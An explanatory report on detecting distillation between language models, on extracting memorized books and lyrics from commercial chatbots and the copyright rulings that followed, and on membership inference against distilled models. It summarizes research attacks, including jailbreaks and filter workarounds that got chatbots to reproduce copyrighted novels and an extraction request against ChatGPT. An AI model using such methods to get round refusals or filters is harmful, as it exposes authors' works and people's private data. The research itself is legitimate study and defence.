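Suppose the proxy gives "so" a probability of 0.5, "hence" 0.1 and "then" 0.4, and the first two are green. L is 0.6, and the adjustments are +0.20 for "so", +0.04 for "hence" and −0.24 for "then". Most of the boost goes to "so", which a student is likely to use.

In one comparison on school maths problems, where the teacher was equally accurate under both methods, the fingerprint gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary watermark 0.09. Neither result is strong enough to support a serious accusation. A stronger fingerprint makes the teacher less accurate, and at one setting it solved only 52 percent of the problems. Allouah and colleagues measured 87 percent for the same teacher without alterations, though under somewhat different conditions. The fingerprint's designers expect providers to mark only the answers they send to suspected distillers.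 This would spare most customers the loss of accuracy, but the signal weakens as the marked share of the student's training data falls.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* also proposes a watermark for student models to inherit, and requires that it not lower the accuracy of either the teacher or the student. A distiller whose training fails would presumably look for the reason, and might find the watermark.

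Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, improved the test instead of the watermark. The researchers, who work at Meta, found that training on watermarked text changes a student's weights in two ways. Most of the change comes from learning the task, and any student would show it. A small remainder depends on the key. Their test looks for signs of this remainder in the suspect's answers:

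1. The owner has the teacher answer a set of questions many times, once under the real key and once under each of many decoy keys that it has never used.
2. The owner calculates how a small separate model would change if it trained on each set of answers, and does the same for the suspect's answers to similar questions.
3. The owner subtracts the kinds of change that answers from ordinary, undistilled models also produce.
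4. The owner ranks the keys by how closely the change that is left matches the suspect's.

If the suspect model never trained on the watermarked text, the real key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 999 decoy keys, it would come first by chance in one test out of a thousand, on average.

The researchers tried this on 1,200 students of a DeepSeek model. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, they detected 79 percent of the students when the watermark had its shortest window and 45 percent when it had its longest. The test by Sander and colleagues detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. The signal survived reinforcement learning, but further training on unmarked text made it harder to detect.

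Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text generated by Claude models released since August 2026. Kimi K3 came out before then, so a watermark can't show whether Moonshot trained it on Claude's output.

### Tests that need no watermark

Without a watermark, an investigator has to judge whether one model's text looks as if another model learned from it. An obvious approach is to measure how well the suspect predicts each possible teacher's text, but some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, therefore compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. Here is an invented example, in which a lower loss means better prediction:

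| Possible teacher | Earlier version's loss | Suspect's loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The suspect predicts B's text better, but it has improved much more on A's, so A is the likelier teacher.

The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, trained 19 student models and used the test to identify each one's teacher from four candidates. It was right every time. It also correctly identified R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of seven public models. However, the test failed on all seven when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. This is a serious weakness for American companies, whose best models hide their reasoning.

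It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the teacher. The researchers removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher. It made no such errors when they had calibrated it on other students of the same teachers, but five errors in 19 cases when they had calibrated it without the teacher in question.

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose history is unknown. The results suggested that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had learned from R1, and that R1 might have learned from OpenAI's o1 or an earlier QwQ model. The method also ranked R1 and the earlier QwQ as the most likely teachers of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model. The researchers consider this result highly uncertain because they had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS and used the much older GPT-2 XL instead. One possible explanation is that R1, the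 earlier QwQ and GPT-OSS all resemble o1, whose hidden reasoning the test couldn't use. An investigator who took the ranking at face value might accuse OpenAI of copying models that may have learned from OpenAI's own.

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how similar many models' responses were and whether a model misidentified itself as another, for example by naming the wrong developer. They found high "distillation degrees" in most well-known models, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. Base models, which have only been pre-trained, scored higher than finished ones. This fits accidental copying from the web at least as well as deliberate distillation, which usually happens in post-training.

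### Comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

Panfilov and colleagues had a rarer kind of evidence: some of Claude Opus 4.8's hidden reasoning, which they had recovered through the replay flaw. They compared it with the reasoning of several open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

In one experiment, they started Kimi K3's reasoning with the first 1 percent of Opus's reasoning on the same question, usually just a few words. Kimi K3 wrote the rest and then answered the question. The researchers did the same with Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, and measured how many words and short phrases each answer shared with the start of Opus's answer:

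| Model and type of question | Overlap without Opus's opening words | Overlap with them |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, science and maths | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3, other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling, science and maths | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling, other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |

When the researchers gave the models opening words from Opus, Kimi K3's answers became more like Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions, while Inkling's hardly changed. When they gave Kimi K3 opening words from Inkling instead, its answers did not become significantly more like Inkling's. The opening words from Opus seem to have triggered a style that Kimi K3 already knew. But without them, Inkling's answers were more like Opus's than Kimi K3's were, so simply comparing the two models' answers would have revealed nothing.

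GLM-5.2 showed a similar effect in its reasoning. After four words from Opus, the number of its 40 most characteristic phrases that matched Opus's rose from none to 15. For Kimi K3, the number rose from none to 12. Many of the matches were variations on a few phrases, such as "hmm let me reconsider", so the count overstates the resemblance.

The researchers also trained software to tell the models' reasoning apart, scoring it on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Giving the models Opus's opening words lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.94 for GLM-5.2 and from 0.99 to 0.97 for Kimi K3, so the software could still distinguish both from Opus almost perfectly. Kimi K3 moved about as far towards Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, when given that model's opening words, so it may simply be quick to adopt a style.

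None of the models had memorized Opus's reasoning in any practical sense. Kimi K3 came closest, but would have needed around ten billion attempts to reproduce a 16-token passage. Panfilov and colleagues state that their analysis cannot establish distillation. They had few problems to work with, and their recovered traces may contain errors. The comparison also provides no evidence about Claude Fable 5, the model that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling.

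### From likeness to theft

Even a clear resemblance can have an innocent explanation. A company can collect chatbots' answers by accident along with other web pages, as DeepSeek said it had. Two companies may also use the same public dataset or hire the same contractors. Sander and colleagues point out that crowd workers sometimes use ChatGPT for their tasks, so a company can buy AI-written text that it believes people wrote.

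A model can also acquire Claude's style from another company's model that was distilled from Claude. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their test would identify if one model wrote the training text and another rewrote it.

Even a small amount of distillation can be detected. In one experiment, the test identified the right teacher after the student had trained on just 32 examples. That few answers could come from a single person's account and would add little to a large model's abilities, so a positive result doesn't show that the student gained much.

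A watermark rules out coincidence as the explanation for similarities between two models. They might independently develop the same habits of phrasing, but they wouldn't independently favour tokens chosen by a secret key. It doesn't rule out copying from the web, because an answer posted online keeps its watermark.

### What would count as proof

A model's owner could use a watermark test to prove that a rival trained on the model's text. For outsiders to trust the result, the owner should register the watermark key with an independent party before testing any models. Otherwise, it could try many keys and report only the one with the best score. The owner should also account for the number of models it tests. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per test, an owner that tests 100 models that weren't trained on its model's text has nearly a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

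Proving that the rival ran a campaign requires the owner's records. If the owner has kept the answers it sent to suspicious accounts, it can use them in the more sensitive version of the test by Sander and colleagues, which worked when only 1 percent of the training data was watermarked. The owner could also use a separate watermark key for those accounts. Finding that key's watermark in a rival's model would make ordinary web pages an unlikely source, though the rival might still have bought the answers from a reseller. The rival's training files or staff testimony would be more conclusive, but the owner would normally need a court or a whistleblower to get them.

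An owner with proof of distillation could close the distiller's remaining accounts and warn other providers, but would still struggle to sue if the distiller had used intermediaries. In a trade-secret case over hidden reasoning, a watermark could show that a rival trained on the stolen text, but not that the text produced the rival's abilities.

The proof might be most useful to a government considering sanctions. A registered watermark test, repeated by an independent laboratory, would be much better evidence than the US agencies' flawed September list of models.

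## Books and songs reproduced by commercial language models

Distillers collect a model's answers to learn from its abilities, but those answers can also contain text the model was trained on. In 2025, researchers got a commercial model to reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Models reproduce some books this way, but not most. Courts in Munich and London have reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights can count as a copy of a work.

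### Why models memorize some texts

Each training step on a passage makes the model slightly more likely to reproduce it, and a passage that occurs hundreds of times in the dataset gets hundreds of steps. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that models generate a sequence about a thousand times as often when it appears ten times in their training data as when it appears once. Famous novels and song lyrics appear on many web pages, in full and in quotations, and a song usually repeats its chorus.

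Larger models memorize more, and distinctive wording is easier to memorize. "She opened the door and" has thousands of plausible continuations, many of them in the training data, but an invented name followed by an odd turn of phrase may have only one. The model can give that continuation a very high probability without making its other predictions worse.

### Early extractions from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

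Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that outsiders could recover text from a model's training data. They extracted more than 600 passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these passages appeared in only one training document each.

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. Developers later trained their models to behave as assistants, and a chatbot given half a paragraph tends to comment on it or ask what the user wants. The usual extraction tests therefore found very little, so this later training seemed to have solved the problem.

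In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that training ChatGPT to act as an assistant had changed how it normally responded but had not removed memorized text from its weights. They found an unusual kind of request that made the model stop behaving like an assistant and produce training text instead. With about $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 passages, the longest slightly over 4,000 characters.

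### How likely a passage is to come out

In the standard test for extraction, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text and give the model the first 50. If the model then produces the other 50 exactly, the passage counts as extractable. Researchers usually run the test once, always selecting the model's most likely next token.

A single run can miss much of what a model has memorized. Suppose a model is nearly certain of every token in a passage except one, where it assigns the correct word a probability of 0.4 and a synonym 0.6. The standard test always selects the most probable token, so it never produces the exact passage. But commercial chatbots normally choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user would get the exact passage on about 40 percent of attempts.

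Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, much as pass@k does for maths problems. If one attempt reproduces the passage with probability p, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a passage of 50 tokens, p is the product of the 50 individual probabilities. The table assumes that every token has the same probability:

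| Probability of each correct token | Chance of the whole passage in one attempt | Attempts needed for at least a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.364 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.0052 | 446 |
| 0.50 | 0.0000000000000009 | More than 2 million billion |

A drop in probability from 0.98 to 0.90 per token makes extraction about 70 times harder. Extraction may still be practical, because a computer can easily send 446 requests. In the last row, the model predicts half the tokens correctly, which would be a good result for a novel it had never seen, but it has practically no chance of reproducing the passage. This is why researchers accept an exact match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as strong evidence of memorization.

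The formula can overstate the danger to private information. A researcher who extracts a novel can compare each attempt with the printed book, but someone who asks a chatbot 446 times for a stranger's phone number may get hundreds of different numbers and need another method, such as membership inference, to tell which one is real.

### Whole books in an open model

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download for memorization of 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given that book's first few words, the model reproduced almost the entire text, which runs to more than 300 pages in print.

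The researchers could do this partly because they ran the model themselves. They used beam search, which tracks several possible continuations and pursues the most probable ones, and they got the same result every time. Customers of a commercial model can't choose such a method, and they also face any refusals and filters the provider has added. The result for Llama therefore didn't show that anyone could extract a book from a commercial service.

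### Whole books from commercial models

Three of the same researchers studied that question in *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). In August and September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on thirteen books, eleven of them still under copyright in the United States. Most were books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the sample is weak evidence about a typical book.

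For each book, the researchers gave the model a short opening passage and asked for the rest, then kept asking it to continue without supplying any more of the text. Gemini and Grok complied. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's refusals) that tried many altered versions of the request.

A model may skip a word or change a spelling in the middle of a long copied passage, so Ahmed and colleagues used software that allowed for small gaps. It found runs of words that appeared in the same order in the book and in the model's output, joined runs separated by no more than a couple of words, and discarded any that were still shorter than 20 words. It then joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discarded any shorter than 100 words. The score, called near-verbatim recall, is the number of matching words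 left divided by the number of words in the book.

Suppose a model is reproducing a 500-word story. It gets 60 words right, changes one, gets the next 70 right and then diverges from the original, except for a 15-word phrase near the end. The first two runs count as one 130-word match, and the 15-word phrase is too short to count. The recall is 130/500, or 26 percent. This measure is conservative because it ignores short matches and any passage reproduced out of order.

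These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

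Claude also reproduced more than 94 percent of George Orwell's *1984* and of two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10 percent or less, but even a low percentage can amount to thousands of words. The 4 percent from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and the 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced was about 3,700.

As a check, the researchers tested the models on a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had collected their training data. None of the models could continue it. They also all failed to continue *The Duchess War*, an older novel in the same collection of pirated books as the others. A book's presence in a widely used dataset evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it.

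The table doesn't show which model memorizes most, because the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each model and usually reported the best run. GPT-4.1's low score reflects its refusals as much as its memory, because the model stopped at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried refused requests, they recovered more of several books.

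This is an impractical way to pirate a novel, since a used paperback costs far less than $120 and has no missing passages. But the price matters less to an author who wants to know whether a company's model contains the book, or to a court that has to decide what the company copied.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By the end of November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot's menu, though this may have been a routine retirement unrelated to the findings. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

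### A disputed test of fine-tuned models

Some providers let customers fine-tune a commercial model on their own examples. Fine-tuning can weaken the training that makes a model refuse, and researchers had used it to recover *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT before *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) applied it to books. That study fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some of an author's books and tested them on others it had held back, 81 in all. It reported that the models could reproduce as much as 85 to 90 percent of a book.

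That figure probably overstates what the models had memorized, as Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The researchers prompted each model with plot summaries of short excerpts from the book and collected 100 attempts at every excerpt. They counted any match of five words or more, anywhere in the book, and combined the matches from all the attempts. The usual standard is much stricter, at about 37 words. A competent writer who produced a hundred times the length of a novel, in the same style and about the same events, would reproduce many of its five-word phrases by chance.

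The summaries made such matches more likely. For example, if a summary included "Maria and her brother Tom took the canal path home", a model might well write "Maria and Tom walked home along the canal", which could be the book's exact sentence. The researchers removed matches that copied five consecutive words from the summary, but this one would remain because the model reworded the summary.

The researchers didn't run the same test on books published after the models' training, which would have been a good way to measure the problem. When they fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories instead of real books, GPT-4o still scored 19.4 percent on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, without producing a matching run longer than 18 words. They described this result as near-zero extraction, although in the main experiments they treated the same kind of score as a measure of how much of a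 book the model had memorized.

Cooper isn't neutral, having helped design the competing measure that Ahmed and colleagues used, but anyone can check these objections against the paper's method. Cooper accepts that some of the fine-tuned models produced genuine extracts, the longest about 460 words, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of hidden memorization, but the experiments don't show how much.

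The dispute has practical consequences because people preparing copyright lawsuits have asked Cooper about citing the paper. The matches are scattered fragments, and a user would need the book itself to write the summaries and put the pieces in order, which weakens the paper's claim that the output could substitute for the original books. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book.

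None of these tests covers a model released in 2026. Newer models may refuse more reliably, but that wouldn't show that they have memorized less.

### What the usual protections leave

Encrypting the training data and the weights guards against theft, but Ahmed and colleagues needed only the models' answers.

Refusals make extraction harder. GPT-4.1's refusals were the most effective, limiting a single run to one chapter. But models don't refuse consistently. Grok continued *1984* through 23 requests and refused the next one, while GPT-4.1 sometimes complied with a request it had just refused. If a model refuses 99.9 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 99.3 percent.

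An output filter checks the model's answer before the user receives it and can block protected text that the model would otherwise reproduce. Google's filter cut off several early Gemini runs, with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, until the researchers found a way around it. To filter this way, the provider needs a copy or fingerprint of every text it wants to protect, which is feasible for bestsellers but much harder for millions of web pages and private records.

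The provider also has to decide how close a match must be before the filter blocks it. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2022 that a filter for exact matches gives a "false sense of privacy", because the model can still produce a slightly altered version. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal paper, notes that models can sometimes produce near-verbatim copies of works that nobody can extract word for word. A filter with looser matching catches more of these copies but also blocks students and reviewers who want to quote a few lines. If the filter permits short quotations, the provider has to track how much of a book each customer has already received.

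Filters protect only the service that runs them. Anyone who downloads an open model can use it without one.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorization. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found a 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times in one widely used dataset. Models they trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about a tenth as often. Deduplication protects obscure texts better than famous ones, because software can delete 500 identical copies of a novel, but it's harder to find every review, fan site and school worksheet that quotes from it. Developers also sometimes train on their best sources several times, which has much the same effect as leaving duplicates in. And deduplication can't help when a model memorizes a text from a single document, as GPT-2 did.

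Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record, has a similar gap. It protects a patient whose details appear once better than a novel quoted on thousands of pages, because the novel's text is spread across many records.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

If only a model's outputs can infringe copyright, a provider could comply with the law by blocking the infringing ones. But if the weights contain copies of protected works, the developer may be infringing just by keeping the model on a server, however good its filters are.

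The Munich Regional Court took the second view on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and lyricists, had sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole.

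According to PwC's *LG München*, the Munich Regional Court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and decided that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the model's parameters must contain the lyrics in a form the model could reproduce. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court treated both the memorization and the answers as acts of reproduction. European law has an exception for text and data mining that lets people copy works to analyse them. The court held that this exception covered preparing the training data but not the training itself.

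The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI has appealed.

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, had sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that the model's weights "are not themselves an infringing copy" and do not store one, in a passage quoted by the European legal database IRIS Merlin.

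The two courts answered different questions, so this ruling doesn't contradict the Munich decision as directly as it seems to. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" because making its weights would have broken copyright law if Stability AI had done it in the United Kingdom. As the law firm Burges Salmon points out, Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs. The judge therefore didn't have to decide what would follow if a claimant proved that a model could reproduce a particular work, whereas GEMA's case depended on that proof.

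In December 2025, the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point "both novel and important" and saying that reasonable lawyers could disagree about it (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win for Getty could go further than the Munich ruling, because a model might then count as an infringing copy even if nobody could extract anything from it.

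### The Suno ruling

The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the model reproduced the six songs at issue, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", in response to relatively simple prompts. The court again held that memorization in the model was reproduction and that the data-mining exception didn't cover it.

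Suno had trained its model in the United States, so the court applied American law to the training and rejected Suno's fair use defence. It found that Suno had copied the songs from YouTube by getting around the site's download restrictions. Reed Smith, another law firm, notes that the court could rule on acts in the United States only because of special rules for collecting societies, which an individual songwriter couldn't use.

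The judges compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, according to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter. Both formats discard some detail to save space, but an MP3 of a song is still considered a copy of it. An MP3 is also only numbers, which answers the objection that a model can't contain a song because its weights are only numbers. The comparison fits less well in that a model's weights are used for everything it generates, while an MP3 file holds one recording that any player will reproduce. Whether a model outputs a particular song depends on the request and partly on chance.

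The law is unsettled on the cases in between. A model that reproduces a verse on 36 percent of attempts looks much like a store of that verse. At 0.5 percent, a persistent user would still get the verse eventually, though most users never would. The Munich cases avoided this difficulty because simple requests were enough to obtain the text. Claude's reproduction of *1984* would be a harder case because it required a jailbreak.

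Complying with the ruling could also be difficult. The court ordered Suno to stop storing the six songs "as parameters or other data structures inside the model", in the words of PPC Land, a trade news site. Removing the songs completely would require retraining the model. Suno could instead withdraw the model from Germany or buy a licence, which is what GEMA wants. The judgment is not yet final, according to RAUE (2026), the firm that represented GEMA.

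### American cases and the EU's highest court

American judges have so far concentrated on training. In June 2025, two federal judges, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, ruled that training a language model on books can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in both cases had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Future claimants can look for that evidence with methods like those Ahmed and colleagues used, but each would need to find it for their own book, and most books in the experiments yielded little.

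An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's responses infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to. Its ruling may settle part of the question for the whole European Union. Liability for responses would push providers towards better filters, whatever the judges decide about model weights.

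### When a model counts as personal data

Whether a model's weights contain personal data also matters under European privacy law. If they do, the developer has duties to the people concerned, who may ask to see their data or have it erased. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took the position that language models store no personal data, so keeping a model on a server doesn't trigger these duties. Personal data in the model's answers could still trigger them.

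The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, was more cautious in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each one separately. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people whose data it was trained on, or obtain those data by questioning it. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

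This test depends on how difficult extraction is, so refusals, filters and the removal of names before training can count in a developer's favour. These measures count for much less under the Munich court's approach, which treats a memorized song as a copy even if a filter blocks it from the output. A developer also can't assume that training data is hard to extract because a model rarely reveals it in ordinary conversations. ChatGPT appeared to reveal very little until Nasr and colleagues found the right kind of request, which they exploited for only $200.

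The opinion also covers models trained on personal data that the developer had no right to use. If the model is anonymous, privacy law generally doesn't apply to its later use. If it isn't, the original violation may make deploying the model unlawful, and a company that buys the model is expected to check how the developer obtained the data.

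## When a distilled model carries over its teacher's training data

A hospital that has trained a model on patients' records may be reluctant to release it, because outsiders could use it to extract information about those records. The hospital could instead use the model as a teacher, train a student model on its answers to harmless public questions, and release only the student, which would not be trained on any patient's record. In experiments, such students usually reveal less than their teachers, but they can still reveal whose records the teacher was trained on.

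### Why distillation looked like a privacy filter

Private information can reach the student only through the teacher's answers, and most of what a teacher retains about one patient is irrelevant to a public question such as what side effects aspirin has. The student is also usually smaller, so it can memorize less.

*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) also gives a mathematical reason. If the student learns about the patients only through the teacher, it can't contain more information about them than the teacher does. The best possible attack on the student is therefore no better than the best possible attack on the teacher.

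Distillation also let developers train the teacher in the ordinary way, whereas training with a formal privacy guarantee tends to make a model less accurate. For these reasons, several proposed defences relied on distillation, some with an ensemble of teachers. But the mathematical argument only sets an upper limit on leakage. A student could leak almost nothing or almost as much as its teacher, and finding out which requires an experiment.

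### Comparing models trained with and without a record

Most of these experiments use membership inference. The simplest version compares the model's loss on a record with a fixed threshold. It can mistake a routine discharge letter for training data because such letters are easy to predict, and it may miss an unusual letter that the model did train on because it is still hard to predict.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, avoids this by setting a separate standard for each record. The tester trains many comparison models, half of them with the record and half without, and measures each one's loss on it. The score for record x is

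Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ)

where ℓ is the loss of the model under test, p_in(ℓ) is how likely that loss is for a model that trained on the record, and p_out(ℓ) is how likely it is for a model that didn't. The tester estimates both by fitting a bell curve to each group's losses.

Suppose the losses on an unusual letter average 2.0 with the letter in the training data and 2.6 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the hospital's model has a loss of 2.1, the likelihood ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence that the letter was in the training data. For a routine letter, the averages might be 1.00 and 1.05, with the same standard deviation. A loss of 1.00 then gives a ratio of only 1.03, which is almost no evidence, even though the loss is much lower.

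### Why false alarms matter more than average accuracy

Researchers often summarize such a test by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Like average accuracy, the AUC can hide whether the test can identify anyone with confidence, which is what matters most for privacy.

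Imagine a city of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have records in the hospital's training data, and two tests for finding them:

| | Cautious test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged (true positives) | 100 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Other people flagged (false positives) | 99 of 99,000 | 39,600 of 99,000 |
| Accuracy, averaged over the two groups | 55% | 60% |
| Chance that a flagged person is a patient | 50% | 1.5% |

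The broad test has the higher average accuracy, but its results are useless to an attacker. The cautious test misses 90 percent of the patients but puts the other 10 percent at serious risk. Researchers therefore fix a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 or 1 percent, and report the share of training-set members that the test identifies at that rate.

### How well the test works on language models

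LiRA takes a lot of computation because the tester has to train many models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on web text. They used 128 comparison models for each main attack.

When the researchers trained each model in a typical way, with one pass through an amount of text suited to its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. A 140-million-weight model reached 0.753 after one pass through about a seventh of the usual amount of text. Repetition also made records easier to identify. A 44-million-weight model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. A larger model reached 0.797 after ten passes.

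Even the highest-scoring results were often wrong. Of the top 1,000 passages for one model, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. None of the 713 was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. A model can evidently show signs of having trained on a passage without being able to reproduce it.

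These results are fairly reassuring about pre-training, especially since nobody could afford to build 128 copies of a leading commercial model. They are less reassuring for the hospital, which would probably fine-tune an existing model on a small set of records. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models on 5,500 records each, and the best attack on each model had an AUC between 0.93 and 0.98.

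### The red parrot

Jagielski and colleagues were the first to thoroughly test distillation as a privacy defence, using small photographs, Wikipedia text, shopping records and hospital records. In the photograph experiment, they trained teachers on 30,000 images and students on the teachers' probabilities for 14,725 other images, after removing near-duplicates. To attack a student, they repeated the process many times, training teachers with and without a given image and distilling each into a student for comparison.

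On average, the students revealed less than their teachers, but the benefit varied widely between records. For one record in twenty, distillation reduced the attack's accuracy by less than 8 percentage points in the photograph dataset, 5 in the shopping dataset and 4 in the hospital dataset. The records that leaked most from students tended to be those that leaked most from teachers, and these are often unusual. A patient with a rare disease therefore gets less protection than the average suggests.

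One of the exposed images was a red parrot. The researchers looked only at predictions for ten of the student's images and could tell with 73 percent accuracy whether a teacher had trained on the parrot. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The other eight had similar red colours, and a teacher that had learned to label the parrot a bird also gave "bird" a slightly different probability for them.

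Hinton's student model also learned to recognise a handwritten 3 from small probabilities like these, and here the probabilities contained some information about a single photograph. Lowering the temperature, which removes some of this detail, made the attack moderately weaker. Putting near-duplicates back into the student's data made the attack stronger.

The attacks required extensive knowledge and computing power, and the models were tiny by today's standards. However, the attacks also apply to adversarial distillation. A rival that has distilled a company's model can run membership tests on its own copy as often as it likes, and the company cannot see or limit the queries.

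### Language-model students

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, keeping the teacher's 5,500 private records separate from the 5,500 used for distillation. Across six distillation methods, the strongest attacks on the students had AUCs from 0.64 to 0.83, which shows that the students did leak membership information. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, though, the attacks on the GPT-2 students caught only 6 to 7 percent of members on average, barely more than the 5 percent expected from guessing, so an attacker could identify few members with confidence.

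Student models trained on the teacher's written answers were the most exposed at low false-positive rates. Text contains less detail than the teacher's probabilities, but the teacher sometimes copied private sentences into its answers, and the student then trained directly on those sentences.

*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared 12 teachers with their students and found that the teachers protected training records better. This is consistent with the mathematical limit, which applies to the best possible attack on a student that learns about the records only from the teacher. A weaker attack can work better on the student than on the teacher.

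On-policy distillation, a newer form of training, creates another route for leaks. The student writes its own answer, and the teacher corrects it by supplying its own probabilities at each token. Developers sometimes show the teacher a reference answer that the student never sees, such as a doctor's confidential notes on a case. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether outsiders could tell which reference answers the teacher had seen.

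Earlier tests averaged an AUC of only 0.614, even when the researchers chose the best test for each of 15 students. The training doesn't push the student to reproduce the notes, so its loss on them hardly changes. Lu and colleagues instead compared the student's probability for each token in its newly written answers with the probabilities from eight models trained without the record. This raised the average AUC to 0.875. In one maths experiment, the student's probability was the highest of the nine for only 7 percent of tokens, but these tokens provided most of the evidence.

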